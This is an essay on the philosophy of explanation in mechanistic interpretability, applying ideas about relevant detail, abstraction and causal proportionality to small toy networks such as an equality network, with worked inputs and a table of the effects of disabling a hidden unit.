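In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams and colleagues argue that interpretability researchers often assume a view of what makes a good explanation or which level to use, and that experiments alone may not expose these assumptions. Philosophers of science have already studied such questions in biology. For example, one explanation can treat the firing of a nerve cell as a simple activity of a component, while another explains the firing itself through channels that open and close in the cell's membrane.

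In the small network that outputs the larger of x and y, the weights explain what the neuron does, and the neuron helps explain what the whole network does. The explanation by weights adds to the explanation by neurons without replacing it.

On this view, the best way to divide a network depends on whether researchers want to control its outputs, understand how it generalizes or detect deception. Williams and colleagues also warn against separating a network's mechanism from its behavior. A part's role depends on what it contributes to the whole, so researchers should study unusual inputs and patterns of failure as well as activations.

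This picture works best when larger parts contain smaller ones, but an algorithm's variables do not always fit it. In the relabeled shortcut circuit, for example, no separate part holds B2, so there is no component whose inner workings we could examine. The picture also does not show which of two explanations is right when their predictions differ.

Williams and colleagues propose judging a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention, rather than how well it mirrors the network's "real" structure. This is sound advice if it means that no single set of parts is privileged, but a decomposition can still misdescribe a network. The algorithm that fails on 4, 5, 7, 7 misdescribes that run, even if it is the best choice for some other purpose.

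### Which details matter

Philosophers of neuroscience have debated a related question, how much detail an explanation should contain. In *Are More Details Better?* (2020), Carl Craver and David Kaplan argued that only relevant details improve an explanation, and that relevance depends on what we want to explain and what we contrast it with. They rejected a reading of some of their earlier work, which had seemed to imply that more detail always makes an explanation better. On that reading, explaining a neural network by its weights would always be better than explaining it by its algorithm.

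The equality network answers no on 0, 0, 1, 0, with an output of y = 1 − 0.99 = 0.01. If we replace both weights of 0.99 with 0.5, y becomes 0.5 but the answer is still no. Any weight from 0 up to but not including 1 gives the right answer on all sixteen inputs. The exact weight therefore helps explain why y is 0.01 rather than 0.5, but not why the answer is no rather than yes.

In *Mechanistic Abstraction* (2016), Boone and Piccinini argued that even an ideally complete mechanistic explanation omits some details, because it usually concerns a phenomenon that many systems share and has to leave out features that vary between them. An explanation of how both versions of the small network find the larger number should omit whether one neuron or two half-strength neurons hold the difference. We need that detail to explain why disabling one neuron lowers the output more in one network than in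 the other.

These two positions are closer than the slogans "more detail" and "more abstraction" suggest, since in both the right amount of detail depends on what we are explaining. But researchers may not know in advance which details are relevant, because a detail that seems irrelevant on one set of inputs can matter on another. For example, a weight of 0.3 works on all sixteen inputs of the equality network, but if objects can have more values, it fails on 0, 1, 0, 3. The network then has y = 2 − 0.3 × 4 = 0.8 and outputs no, although both pairs differ.

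### Neither too specific nor too general

In *Mental Causation* (1992), Yablo proposed that a cause should include what the effect required and leave out what it did not, a condition he called proportionality. If a bird pecks at red things, "crimson" is too specific as the cause of its pecking, and "colored" is too general, because the bird would not have pecked at blue. Woodward's *Causation in Biology* (2010) expresses the idea in terms of interventions. A good description of a cause identifies which changes to it would change the effect, and it does not distinguish between states that make no difference.

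We can use this condition to choose between a circuit and an algorithm. Suppose we want to explain why the equality network answers no on 1, 0, 1, 1. Here are three possible explanations:

- "h1 is 1" is too specific. On 0, 1, 1, 1, h1 is 0 but the answer is still no.
- "The four objects are not all the same" is too general. It is also true of 1, 0, 1, 0, where the answer is yes.
- "Exactly one pair matches" is proportional. It is true on every input for which the answer is no and false on every other input.

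The proportional explanation uses the results of the two comparisons, so the algorithm is the better level for explaining the answer. But suppose we want to know what happens if we disable h1 by setting it to 0.

| Input | h1, h2 | First pair | Normal answer | Answer with h1 disabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 1, 1 | 1, 0 | differs | no | yes |
| 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 1 | differs | no | no |
| 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0 | matches | yes | yes |

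The algorithm treats the first two inputs alike, so it cannot explain why disabling h1 changes only one of the answers. The values of h1 and h2 do explain this, so we should choose the circuit here. The circuit does not refute the algorithm, which still explains the network's answers when no part is disabled.

Proportionality gives a clear result here because we specified the effect and compared several inputs. It gives less guidance if we consider too few alternatives. If we had compared only 1, 0, 1, 1 with 0, 0, 1, 1, h1 would have been 1 exactly when the answer was no, so "h1 is 1" would have seemed proportional. We would have learned that it was too specific only by running the network on an input such as 0, 1, 1, 1.
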